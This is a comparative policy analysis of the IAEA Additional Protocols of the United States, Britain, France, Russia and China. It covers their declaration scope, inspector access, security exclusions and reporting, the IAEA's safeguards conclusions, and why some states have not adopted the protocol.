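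Britain's access articles have no equivalent of the American national security exclusion, and they allow managed access only on the three grounds in the Model Additional Protocol, which do not include military secrecy. But Britain's safeguards agreement, published by the IAEA as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021), lets the country remove a facility from its list at any time for national security reasons if it gives advance notice. If Britain cannot let inspectors take samples at a place they have named, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at adjacent places or by other means. Britain also has fewer sensitive places to protect, because most purely domestic work never enters its declaration.

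### Euratom and the change in the British text

Britain's first protocol was between Britain, the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six western European countries founded in 1957 to create a common nuclear market. Euratom runs its own inspections of civil nuclear material. According to del Picchia, it checks whether operators use material as they told Euratom they would, while the IAEA checks whether a state is keeping its non-proliferation commitments.

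The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005) is the official edition of the UK's Additional Protocol, which the parties signed in September 1998 and which entered into force on 30 April 2004. The protocol divided reporting between Euratom and the British government according to what Euratom already tracked. Euratom reported on mines, impure uranium and thorium, and material exempt from safeguards. The government reported on research, manufacturing, equipment and ten-year plans, and the two shared responsibility for reporting on waste.

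The categories and their link conditions were otherwise almost the same as today's. The one important difference was that the 1998 text counted only non-nuclear-weapon states "outside of the Community" for trade in impure uranium and thorium, the listed wastes and listed equipment. So Britain did not have to report such trade with Germany, the Netherlands or any other Euratom member.

This exemption treated Euratom's territory as a single market, as did the protocol of the non-nuclear-weapon members. Under the European Commission's text, those states report equipment exports only when the goods leave the Community, and the IAEA may ask them to confirm an import only if a state outside the Community has reported the sale. So if the English factory had shipped rotor tubes to a German plant in 2010, Britain would not have reported the shipment, and the IAEA could not have used this procedure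 to ask Germany to confirm its arrival. Britain would still have declared the factory itself, because the clause on manufacturing had no exemption for Euratom members.

Britain signed a new safeguards agreement and protocol on 7 June 2018 to prepare for leaving Euratom. The new agreement took effect at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, when the old one ended, and the 2018 protocol has been in force since that date. The protocol drops the words "outside of the Community", so Britain now reports listed exports to Germany as it does those to Japan. The British government also took over Euratom's share of the reporting. A German export to Britain now leaves the Community, so Germany must report it and the IAEA can ask Britain to confirm it.

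Britain's departure from Euratom therefore gave the IAEA more information about trade between Britain and its neighbours. This was probably a side effect, since there was no obvious reason for a bilateral text to keep an exemption for a market Britain had left.

### What France leaves out

France signed its protocol in 1998, on the same day that Britain signed its first, and both entered into force on the same day in 2004. The official text is the IAEA's *Protocole additionnel à l'Accord entre la France* (2005), INFCIRC/290/Add.1. France is still a member of Euratom, which reports on mines and on impure uranium and thorium. The French text omits everything that the British one omits, as well as some other provisions.

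| Subject | United Kingdom, 2018 text | France |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed research | For, with or relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state | In cooperation with one |
| Listed manufacturing | Linked with fuel-cycle operations in one | In cooperation with people or companies in one |
| Material exempt from safeguards | Declared if processed or used for one | Not declared |
| Ten-year plans | All approved plans for the civil fuel cycle | Only approved plans for cooperation with one |
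| Trade in listed equipment | With any non-nuclear-weapon state | With those outside Euratom |
| Visits to selected facilities, mines and waste locations | Yes | No |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two hours or less on a site already under inspection | At least 24 hours |
| Samples at a place the IAEA names | Yes, with a look around if they settle nothing | Yes, but France must agree to any further step |
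| Sampling across a region | Yes, on conditions | No |

The French protocol's changed wording on ten-year plans leaves out the main declaration that Britain makes about its domestic industry. If both countries approved a new enrichment plant for their own reactors, Britain would include the plan in its declaration and France would not.

French access is also much narrower. Inspectors may visit the research locations, factories and importers that France has declared to settle questions about the declaration. They may also take samples elsewhere if that helps them detect clandestine activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The protocol gives them no right to visit a mine, a waste store or a reactor as such, although they can inspect selected facilities under France's older voluntary offer agreement.

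Both published comparisons of the French text with the model have gaps. The French foreign ministry's table, which del Picchia reproduces, lists the loss of access to sites and decommissioned facilities but not to mines and waste locations. Article 5 of the protocol shows that France dropped those too, as Uribe and colleagues noted. Their comparison does not mention that the British and French ten-year plans differ or that France removed the two-hour notice.

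Some of what France declares was not new in 2004. It had already made two separate offers to the IAEA, published in 1984 and 1992, to report its peaceful trade in nuclear material, uranium concentrates and thorium with non-nuclear-weapon states. The protocol added information on research, manufacturing and equipment, which can show what technology another country is trying to acquire and how far it has got. Del Picchia gives the example of complete rotor assemblies, which point to enrichment. This information is more useful from France than from most states because France is one of the world's three largest nuclear suppliers and had about 450 specialised nuclear companies in 2009.

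### How French law applies the protocol

The protocol binds the French state, but companies and laboratories hold the information it declares. France has sent declarations since 2004. The Euratom Technical Committee, a body under the prime minister, is responsible for them. The state's radiation protection and nuclear safety institute, IRSN, prepared them on the committee's behalf, according to its *Manuel de déclaration* (2016). Companies entered their data on a secure website called PASTEL, described in IRSN's leaflet for companies, *Protocole additionnel* (2023).

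For years the French government collected this information without a statute that fully set out what companies had to provide. A bill to create one went to the Senate in the 2006–07 session, and the Senate's foreign affairs committee amended it in June 2013. The bill was still at its first reading in the National Assembly in January 2016, more than eleven years after the protocol had entered into force, when Destot (2016) reported on it in *Rapport sur le projet de loi portant application du protocole additionnel*.

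The bill had to define "cooperation" because whether a French company must declare anything depends on that term. The 2013 version defines it as an action with, or in the interest of, a non-nuclear-weapon state or a person established there. The action must also transfer nuclear knowledge or technology to that state, be likely to change the character or capacity of a fuel cycle, or lead to production from one of the listed manufacturing activities.

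The phrase "in the interest of" helps the definition cover a subcontractor that makes tubes for another French company's export order, but the definition still leaves out a factory that supplies only French plants. Enrichment Technology France, which makes centrifuge components, is a real counterpart to that factory. The foreign ministry named it among the companies that the law might affect.

The bill also requires such a factory to report each year the production connected with the cooperation, at each place where the work happens. A factory that made 1,000 rotor tubes and sold 100 of them to Japan would report 100. The British wording refers to the scale of operations at the location, which could reasonably mean all 1,000. The IAEA could learn from the higher figure, but not from the lower one, how much the factory could supply if its owners turned to foreign customers.

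The French bill punished a failure to declare with up to two years in prison and a fine of €75,000. The Senate committee thought obstructing inspectors deserved a harsher penalty, and raised it to between two and five years in prison and a fine of between €75,000 and €200,000. According to Del Picchia's comparison, the maximum in Britain is two years for a deliberate failure to declare or for obstruction. If a French company refuses to admit inspectors, the authorities can ask a judge to authorise the visit, and a police officer then attends.

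The bill protects France more than the protocol does in two places. The protocol allows managed access on the Model Additional Protocol's three grounds, and the bill adds the interests of national defence and personal privacy. Under the protocol, the IAEA specifies where it wants to take samples, and if France cannot provide access there, it must do what it reasonably can to help the IAEA elsewhere. Under the bill, the IAEA proposes the area and the French authority accepts it. A national statute cannot reduce France's obligations to the IAEA, but French officials would follow the statute during a visit, and a disagreement over a military site could begin with these two provisions.

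The question had not arisen by June 2013, because the IAEA had never asked for complementary access in France. It carried out twenty ordinary inspections there in 2011 alone and apparently saw no need for the new kind of visit. French officials had held two exercises to practise receiving one.

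## Russia and China: declarations without inspector access

France's protocol gives inspectors a narrow right of access, but Russia's and China's give them none. Russia and China commit to send declarations to the IAEA, chiefly about trade and fuel-cycle work with non-nuclear-weapon states. Their protocols leave out Articles 4 to 9 of the Model Additional Protocol, which cover complementary access and wide-area environmental sampling. The IAEA can ask about the declarations and compare them with other states' reports, but the protocols do not let it check them on site.

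Inspectors can still enter some plants under the older voluntary offer agreements. China has submitted 30 facilities for safeguards, including power reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The IAEA was not safeguarding any facility in Russia in 2009. Inspections under these agreements track nuclear material through the facilities the IAEA has selected, so they would not normally reach a factory that makes centrifuge parts and handles no uranium.

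### What Russia declares

Russia and the IAEA signed their protocol in Vienna on 22 March 2000, in Russian and English versions of equal force. The Russian version, the IAEA's *Дополнительный протокол между Российской Федерацией и Международным агентством по атомной энергии*, has seven categories of declaration and a separate paragraph on private research. Six categories carry the link condition, so they cover only dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. In the seventh, Russia supplies operating details, as agreed with the IAEA, of facilities that the agency has selected for safeguards. No facility was selected in 2009, so Russia would have had nothing to report in that category.

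The table compares the Russian text with Uribe and colleagues' account of China's protocol. Parts of that account are doubtful, as explained below.

| Subject | Russia | China, according to Uribe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed research | For or with a non-nuclear-weapon state | Not declared |
| Operating details of selected facilities | As agreed with the IAEA | Not declared |
| Site maps and buildings | Not declared | Not declared |
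| Listed manufacturing | For or with a non-nuclear-weapon state | The same |
| Mines and concentration plants | Those producing for such a state, with their output for it | Only work for or with such a state |
| Impure uranium and thorium | Large shipments to or from such a state, for non-nuclear use | Only work for or with such a state |
| Material exempt from safeguards | Not declared | Only work for or with such a state |
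| Certain radioactive wastes | Exports to such a state | Only work for or with such a state |
| Exports of listed equipment | Every shipment to such a state | Their text and table disagree |
| Confirmation of imports | At the IAEA's request | Their text and table disagree |
| Ten-year plans | Not declared | Only work for or with such a state |
| Private research on sensitive processes | For or with such a state, with every reasonable effort | For or with such a state, if the IAEA asks |

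Russia's categories are narrower than Britain's in several places. Russia reports the wastes it sends to non-nuclear-weapon states but not those it receives from them, and it reports large shipments of impure uranium only when they are for non-nuclear purposes. It also leaves out its domestic stocks of this material. Uribe and colleagues overlook this omission in both the Russian and British texts.

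The IAEA may ask Russia to clarify anything it has declared, but only as far as the answer matters for safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state. It could not ask about Russia's own fuel cycle for any other purpose.

The Russian text renumbers the provisions it keeps from the model, which can mislead anyone who compares protocols by article number. Russia's Articles 4 to 9 correspond to the model's Articles 10 to 15, which cover matters such as the appointment of inspectors, visas, communications and confidentiality. Export reports under Russia's Article 2.a.vii are the same kind that other states make under Article 2.a.ix. The articles on inspectors look odd in a protocol that provides for no visits, but they could still be useful for inspections under the voluntary offer agreement.

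Russia's Additional Protocol entered into force on 16 October 2007, two weeks after the lower house of the Russian parliament approved ratification and more than seven years after Russia signed it. Russia was the fourth of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring a protocol into force. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets Russian Federation* (2026) confirms the October date, which Uribe and colleagues also give in their table. Their text gives 16 February 2000, which cannot be right because the parties had not yet signed.

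### Two doubtful points about China

China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring its Additional Protocol into force. It signed the protocol on 31 December 1998, and the protocol entered into force on 28 March 2002 (IAEA 2026). The text is published as INFCIRC/369/Add.1, an addendum to China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA of 20 September 1988.

Uribe and colleagues report that China applied the link condition throughout and dropped the model's first three categories: state-backed research, operating details and site descriptions. They also report that China dropped Article 10, under which the IAEA tells a state what the agency has done under the protocol and what it has concluded. Russia kept that article.

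The omission of site descriptions is plausible, since Britain, France and Russia also left them out, but the omission of state-backed research is harder to believe. The *National Report on the Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2000), from the Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, records that in August 1998 China undertook to declare "any relevant information concerning its nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon States". A joint research project with a foreign laboratory is surely cooperation. It would also be strange for China to report private enrichment research, as Uribe and colleagues say it does on request, but not the government's own. If China renumbered its categories as Russia did, comparing them by number could have produced the mistake, though that is only a guess.

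It is also unclear whether China omits import confirmation. Uribe and colleagues write in their text that China omits Article 2.a.ix, which they describe as the article that lets the IAEA ask for confirmation of imports, but their table of omissions does not include it. The article also requires states to report exports of listed equipment. China is unlikely to have dropped that requirement, because it had been offering to report such exports voluntarily since 1993.

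The 1993 offer somewhat supports the view that China left out import confirmation, because China promised to notify the IAEA of imports and exports of nuclear material but only of exports of equipment. However, the offer came five years before the protocol, so it is weak evidence of what the protocol contains. Neither Uribe and colleagues nor China's public statements quote the relevant articles, so both points remain open until someone checks them against INFCIRC/369/Add.1.

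Whether China must confirm imports to the IAEA matters when an exporter falsely names China as the destination. Suppose a company in a non-nuclear-weapon state declares that it has shipped vacuum pumps for an enrichment plant to China, but sends them to a clandestine programme elsewhere. If it had named a Russian buyer, the IAEA could ask the Russian government to confirm the delivery, and Russia would have sixty days to reply. If China has no such duty, the false declaration would be harder to expose.

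### The purposes the two governments state

In a statement to the IAEA on 3 July 1998, quoted by Uribe and colleagues, Russia said its protocol would apply the model's provisions to nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, Russian nuclear material on other states' territory, and fuel-cycle cooperation relevant to non-proliferation with non-nuclear-weapon states. The protocol follows this statement closely, except that it has no separate category for material abroad. In the preamble, the parties add the general aim of making safeguards more effective and efficient, and agree to limit the IAEA's activities to the minimum needed for that aim.

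China's stated purpose is similar. It began reporting trade in nuclear material in 1991 "in the interest of assisting the Agency in its safeguards activities", according to the abstract of the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of exports and imports of nuclear material* (1991). The protocol made part of this voluntary reporting a legal duty and extended it from trade to other kinds of cooperation. In *NPT Preparatory Committee, April 8*, the Chinese ambassador, Hu (2002), announced the protocol's entry into force and said that it reflected China's "positive and responsible attitude" to stronger safeguards and to its own non-proliferation obligations. Prestige was evidently part of the appeal, since Hu also pointed out that China was the first of the five to take this step, as Chinese officials still do in 2026.

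China also wants other countries to accept stricter safeguards than it accepts itself. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) states that China supports making comprehensive safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol universal. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, that means accepting the Protocol's full text, including inspector access. China can defend the difference by citing the NPT's distinction between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, but its example gives other governments little reason to welcome inspectors.

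Neither government said in these statements why inspectors should not have access. During the 1997 negotiations, Russia had cited the cost of inspecting so many facilities. China admits international inspectors to its chemical industry under a different treaty, so it was not opposed to all inspection. Most likely, both governments saw no need for visits to their own territory under protocols meant to detect weapons programmes elsewhere.

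### What disappears with Articles 4 to 9

Britain's protocol has the same purpose but also admits inspectors, whose access can help the IAEA find violations in another country. For example, if a government blames traces of enriched uranium on second-hand British equipment, the IAEA may take samples at the British plant, a right it doesn't have under the Russian and Chinese protocols.

The omission covers every step of a visit, from advance notice to managed access. It also removes Article 8, which lets a state offer the IAEA access to additional places. Russia and China could still offer such access at any time, but the IAEA could not insist on it.

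Because their protocols give inspectors no access, Russia and China also avoid the site preparation and training that the United States needed. Uribe and colleagues conclude that the two countries' show of cooperation benefits the world more than the information they supply. The export reports are more useful than that conclusion suggests, as a single shipment shows.

### A shipment to a customer with an Additional Protocol

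Suppose that on 10 February 2027 a Russian company ships sixty control rods and two heat exchangers to a power reactor in a non-nuclear-weapon state that has the full Additional Protocol in force.

Russian exporters report to the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering (IPPE) in Obninsk, which belongs to the state nuclear corporation, Rosatom. The IPPE's *Рекомендации по заполнению электронной формы уведомлений* (2023), a guide to the electronic form, gives exporters ten days from the date of shipment, so the company must send its notice by 20 February. The notice describes the control rods and gives their number, their destination and the date, which exporters normally take from the customs declaration.

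The company does not report the heat exchangers. They are on Russia's current export control list but not on the list in the protocol's Annex II, which nobody has updated since its publication. Other items, including reactor internals, neutron detection equipment and external thermal shields, go unreported for the same reason, according to IPPE. The IAEA's Board could add the missing items, because the protocol allows it to amend the annex on the advice of a working group.

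IPPE adds the control rods to a draft declaration, and Rosatom sends the final version to the IAEA by 30 May. The following year, Russia must also report the manufacturing, because making control rods is one of the fifteen listed activities. IPPE interprets the scale of this activity as the output of every organisation that takes part in the foreign contract. This seems to include subcontractors, which are easy to miss under a link condition.

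The IAEA now asks the customer's government to confirm the delivery. Suppose it replies that only forty rods have arrived. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a split consignment or twenty rods that cleared Russian customs in March and reached the reactor in April. The IAEA can ask Russia to clarify its figures, because the answer matters for safeguards in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

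If the figures still don't match, inspectors can visit the reactor site at 24 hours' notice to look for the missing rods and examine the delivery records, but they cannot visit the factory. They may therefore confirm that twenty rods are missing without learning whether the factory ever made them, someone diverted them on the way, or a Russian clerk typed the wrong number. The IAEA depends on what the Russian government chooses to tell it for those answers.

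Uribe and colleagues consider much of the Russian and Chinese information redundant, because the IAEA also receives it from non-nuclear-weapon states with protocols of their own. That may be true of large shipments of impure uranium for non-nuclear use, which the importer declares too. But the equipment reports are not redundant, because an importer confirms a delivery only when the IAEA asks, and without the Russian report the IAEA would not know of a delivery to ask about.

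### The same shipment to a customer without one

If the customer's country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, Russia's duties are the same and the IAEA receives the same report by 30 May, but the customer's government has no duty to confirm it. According to *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, the protocol's expanded declaration covers activities that states with only a comprehensive agreement do not have to report. The IAEA can still ask about the control rods, but the government may decline to answer.

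The IAEA can still compare the Russian report with the nuclear facilities and material that the customer's country has declared under its safeguards agreement. If the report gives the destination as a declared reactor that uses rods of this type, the two sources are consistent. That does not prove that all sixty rods reached the reactor, but it gives the IAEA no reason for concern.

The report is a valuable lead, and possibly the only one, if the customer's country has never declared the destination building or has no reactor that could use the rods. The IAEA can ask the government about the discrepancy and look for other evidence, such as reports from other suppliers. It cannot use complementary access to visit the building the next day. Comprehensive agreements allow special inspections in some circumstances, but the IAEA has very rarely asked for one.

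| | Customer with a full Additional Protocol | Customer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's report on the control rods | Due by 30 May | Due by 30 May |
| Customer's confirmation | Compulsory if the IAEA asks | Voluntary |
| Other information for comparison | Site maps, research, manufacturing and ten-year plans, as well as declared material and facilities | Mainly declared material and facilities |
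| If the reports conflict | Inspectors may visit the customer's site at short notice | The IAEA can ask questions, with no right to complementary access |
| Visit to the Russian factory under the protocol | No | No |

The Russian report therefore adds the most information where the IAEA is least able to check it. This is a good reason to want export declarations from nuclear suppliers even without access to their factories. The Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations listed exports of a research reactor to Algeria and very small reactors to Pakistan, Iran, Ghana and Syria, all made before China's protocol existed. A supplier's record of such sales can help the IAEA work out what the buyer is able to do, whether or not the buyer reports them.

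India is a difficult case for this method. It has a protocol, but Hiroshima for Peace describes it as similar to Russia's and China's, which provide for information but not complementary access. If Russia reported a sale to India, neither country's protocol would let inspectors look at the goods. It is also unclear whether Russia must report such a sale. The Russian text of Russia's protocol refers to states that "do not possess" nuclear weapons and does not mention the NPT's 1967 date. India possesses nuclear weapons but can never be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The phrase is the usual Russian term for a non-nuclear-weapon state, so the parties may well have meant the treaty's definition, but they did not include it in the text.

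### Russia's exception for security and national interests

All these comparisons depend on Russia reporting the sale. Article 1 of its protocol lets Russia exempt cases where applying the protocol "would jeopardize the security or the national interest of the Russian Federation", in the English wording that Uribe and colleagues quote. They report no similar clause for China.

They also write that the Russian clause closely resembles the American national security exclusion. Both clauses commit each state to applying the protocol and then exclude certain cases, but the cases are very different. The American clause excludes cases where the IAEA would gain access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to associated places and information. The Russian clause does not mention access, and it protects "national interests" as well as security. In ordinary usage, that phrase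 could include a profitable contract or good relations with a foreign government.

The threshold may also be lower, because the clause in the Russian version applies where the protocol's application *may* damage ("может нанести ущерб") Russia's security or national interests, while the English reads "would jeopardize". The two versions have equal force, so Russia could rely on the weaker condition in a dispute. The protocol does not specify who decides whether the clause applies, and it does not require Russia to tell the IAEA when it has left something out. The American text has the same gaps, which the United States has filled by claiming sole discretion.

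The larger difference comes from what each protocol would cover without its exception. The United States accepted every category of declaration, so it needed a way to keep its own weapons work out of them. Russia's link condition already keeps out nearly all purely domestic work, and inspectors have no access through which they could see anything secret. The Russian exception can therefore remove mostly information about dealings with other countries. This could include a sale that might reveal a clandestine programme abroad, whereas hiding an American weapons laboratory does not much harm the search for such programmes.

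A full Additional Protocol in the customer's country would not make up for the missing report, because that country's government has to confirm only the exports that another state has declared. Inspectors might still notice the equipment during a visit there, and another government might tell the IAEA about the sale. The exception does not change Russia's duties under the NPT, including the ban on helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons.

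## What the five protocols gave the IAEA and whether other states followed

The five protocols range from a nearly complete copy of the Model Additional Protocol to short lists of reports that inspectors cannot check on site.

| | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of declarations | Every category in the model | Most categories, without site descriptions | Fewer categories than Britain | Mainly trade and fuel-cycle work with other countries | Similar to Russia, with some details uncertain |
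| Link condition | None | On most categories, but not on ten-year civil plans | On almost all categories, including ten-year plans | On six of the seven categories | On every category, according to Uribe and colleagues |
| Security exclusion | Activities of direct national security significance, as the United States judges it | None in the protocol | None in the protocol | Cases that may damage security or national interests | None reported |
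| Inspectors' access | All the visits in the model, subject to the exclusion | Selected facilities and declared places, for fewer reasons than in the model; samples elsewhere on conditions | Declared laboratories, factories and importers; samples elsewhere on conditions | None | None |
| Wide-area sampling | Yes, subject to the exclusion | Only to help detect undeclared activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state | No | No | No |
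| Stated purpose | Help the IAEA develop methods for use elsewhere, show commercial parity, encourage others to join | Stop the spread of weapons to non-nuclear-weapon states | The same as Britain | Inform the IAEA about exports to and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states | Assist IAEA safeguards with information on nuclear cooperation |

The five governments hoped to help the IAEA's work in other countries, and the United States also hoped to persuade other states to accept the full text. Both effects are hard to measure, because the declarations are confidential and states had many other reasons to join.

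### The IAEA's conclusions about the five

Every year, the IAEA publishes its conclusions about each group of states in a Safeguards Statement. For 2024, it found no sign of "undeclared withdrawal" of safeguarded material in the nuclear-weapon states (quoted in Hiroshima Prefecture, 2026). In these states, then, inspectors check whether material has left a few buildings without notice.

The table compares this conclusion with those for the other main groups in 2024, using numbers from Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

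| Group | States | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement without a protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
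| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreements allow |
| NPT parties that lack the required agreement | 3 | None |

The numbers barely changed the following year. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA again reached its broadest conclusion for 75 states in its report for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63.

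None of the five can reach the top row of the table, however full its protocol, because none has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA draws the same conclusion for the United States, which accepted almost the whole model text, as for China, whose protocol gives inspectors no access. That conclusion concerns facilities selected under the older voluntary offer agreements, so the IAEA could have reached it even if none of the five had concluded a protocol.

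The IAEA selects very few of these facilities. The total for 2024 was ten, according to figures Hiroshima Prefecture takes from the IAEA's annual report: three each in Britain and France, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. Worldwide, safeguards covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Four of the ten were enrichment or reprocessing plants, where inspectors can get practice they may need elsewhere, and four were storage facilities. The other two were a fuel plant and a Chinese power reactor.

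A government's offer of facilities for inspection indicates little about how much inspection it receives. The Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 30 facilities on China's list in April 2026, but the IAEA had safeguards at only two Chinese facilities in 2024. In France, 17 facilities were open to regular inspection that year, and inspectors made ten visits to three of them, taking 61 person-days in total. Britain's regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its 2024 report. For comparison, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2025.

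### What the reports add elsewhere

If the five protocols have helped the IAEA find violations, they have done so by informing its conclusions about other countries. Outsiders cannot tell how often a supplier's report has exposed a discrepancy in a customer's declaration, because the IAEA keeps both confidential.

A protocol can do much more when it applies to the country under suspicion, as a South Korean case shows. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, recounts that from 1994 the IAEA received information from other governments about South Korean research on enriching uranium with lasers. It asked informally to see the equipment, and South Korea refused. South Korea's own protocol took effect in February 2004. Six months later, the IAEA reported to its Board that the country had failed to declare uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. An export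 report from a nuclear-weapon state could have contributed to this discovery only if the South Korean scientists had bought listed equipment abroad.

Uribe and colleagues objected in 2009 that the Russian and Chinese information often repeats what non-nuclear-weapon states submit themselves. The same objection applies to much of what Britain and France declare, because a foreign partner with a full protocol may report the other side of the same project.

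This overlap must have grown since June 2009, because the number of non-nuclear-weapon states with the full protocol had risen from 86 to 138 by mid-2025. For joint research or large shipments of impure uranium, the IAEA is now more likely to receive reports from both states involved. Equipment exports and sales to customers without a protocol are still exceptions. NTI's *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011) criticized several G8 members for considering nuclear supply contracts with states that refused the protocol, such as Egypt. The buyers would not file matching reports on those sales.

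By contrast, most of the domestic information in the American declarations is not redundant, because no other government reports on American laboratories, mines and factories. It is mainly useful as practice for inspectors.

### How many states accepted the full text

As of 30 June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, according to the IAEA (2025). Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026.

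Coverage is better among non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities, where it matters most. In 2011, NTI counted 62 such states in the NPT, and 47 of them had protocols in force. By April 2019, 51 did, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and only six had not begun negotiations. Most of the world's civil nuclear industry outside the nuclear-weapon states is therefore under the full text, although the governments that accepted it knew from the start that the five had accepted less.

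### The American claim to have led by example

In 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell credited the American signature of June 1998 with influencing many states' early decisions to accept the protocol. That signature came too late to influence the first states. The IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), shows that Australia and Armenia signed in September 1997 and that Australia's protocol was in force by December.

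It is also doubtful that the American example influenced a much larger group, the thirteen members of the European Union, including Austria, that share one protocol. The Board approved their protocol on 11 June 1998, the same day as the American one. They had finished negotiating it before the United States signed its own, and they signed three months after the United States did. The American signature could have encouraged them to sign, but it can't explain why they negotiated the protocol.

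The main industrial states brought their protocols into force before the United States did. Japan's took effect in 1999, Canada's in 2000, Germany's and South Korea's in 2004, and the American protocol in 2009.

The better evidence for American influence comes from before the signature, when acceptance by countries such as Germany and Japan depended on what the five would offer. This suggests that the offers helped get the text adopted, but it doesn't show that the content of each offer mattered much, since the Board accepted the Russian and Chinese offers along with the American one.

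The later figures are also inconclusive. Non-nuclear-weapon states brought the full protocol into force at an average rate of about seven a year between 1997 and mid-2009, and about three a year from then until mid-2025. This slowdown does not show that American ratification in January 2009 had little influence, because the rate would probably have fallen whatever the United States did. The states still outside by then were harder to bring in, since most were developing countries with little or no nuclear industry and a few had firm political objections.

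States also joined the protocol for several other reasons in the same years. Hibbs quotes John Carlson, Australia's former head of safeguards, who thought that governments joined to get assurance about their neighbours' nuclear programmes and to offer the same assurance about their own. Some governments that the IAEA approached from 2010 had no objection to the protocol but knew little about it. Japan, Britain and the United States ran programmes to help such countries prepare their declarations.

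Suppliers also pressed other states to adopt a protocol. Australia made it a condition of all trade in nuclear equipment and material, and the United States and some other countries in effect required it for new trade agreements. In June 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules, began requiring a protocol from buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

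A rise in membership after 1998 is consistent with any of these explanations. A record of a government's deliberations showing that ministers hesitated until the United States signed would be much stronger evidence than the order of the dates.

### Why some states still refuse

In 2019, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies listed the NPT states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate an Additional Protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Syria, Venezuela and North Korea. Iran signed one in 2003 but has never brought it into force. It has applied the protocol for some periods, and stopped again in February 2021.

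Egypt refuses to accept further non-proliferation duties until Israel joins the NPT or agrees to a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. But Hibbs reports that some diplomats believed Egypt opposed any additional verification on principle. If they were right, Egypt might still refuse even if Israel met one of these conditions.

Brazil objects that the nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed and that the nuclear order is unfair. Both Brazil and Argentina argue that the protocol is unnecessary because they inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, and belong to a regional treaty against nuclear weapons. The suppliers' 2011 rule accommodates this argument by accepting a regional safeguards system such as ABACC in place of a protocol. But Argentine officials privately told foreign colleagues that Brazil's resistance troubled them because ABACC cannot inspect at short notice.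 Argentina was unlikely to join the protocol without Brazil.

Other developing countries say more generally that they will not take on new duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and they themselves get too little of the nuclear technology that the NPT promised. This position is common in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, but many members have concluded protocols anyway, 75 of them by 2012. Mexico, for example, objected in international meetings to extra safeguards burdens and then brought its own protocol into force in 2011.

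These reasons mostly concern nuclear weapons, Israel and regional arrangements, so longer declarations from Britain or China would not address them. The United States accepted nearly the whole text and still did not persuade Egypt or Brazil. Equal inspection might remove a useful argument from the states that refuse, but their stated reasons give little cause to think it would change their decisions.

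Non-nuclear-weapon states object to the inequality of safeguards itself, including some that have accepted the protocol. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that members of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states, have asked the five to open more of their facilities to the IAEA. In 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement called on the five to accept comprehensive safeguards. The nuclear-weapon states, for their part, have repeatedly urged all other states to adopt the protocol. In its strategic review of July 2025, reprinted in part in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), France promises to support making the protocol universal.

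Hibbs expected that Egypt and Syria might change their policies only under new governments. Events in Syria have partly matched this expectation. After Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, the interim president let the IAEA visit Dair Alzour, where Israel had bombed what the IAEA considers very likely to have been a secret reactor. His decision applied to one site and did not commit Syria to a protocol.

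### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties to the NPT disagreed again about the status of the protocol at their 2026 Review Conference. The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, for the third time in a row. A specialist blog post, *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), compares the successive drafts.

The conference president's first draft described a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol together as the "enhanced verification standard" for a non-nuclear-weapon state with both in force. The second revision and the last two omitted this sentence, even though it applied only to states that had already joined. Those revisions described the decision to conclude a protocol as voluntary and sovereign, added that a protocol is legally binding once in force, and encouraged all remaining states to conclude one as soon as possible.

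This was a retreat from the 2010 Review Conference, whose final document had included the phrase about an enhanced standard. The European Union went further in June 2026, calling the two instruments the "current verification standard under the NPT", but it could not claim that all parties agreed.

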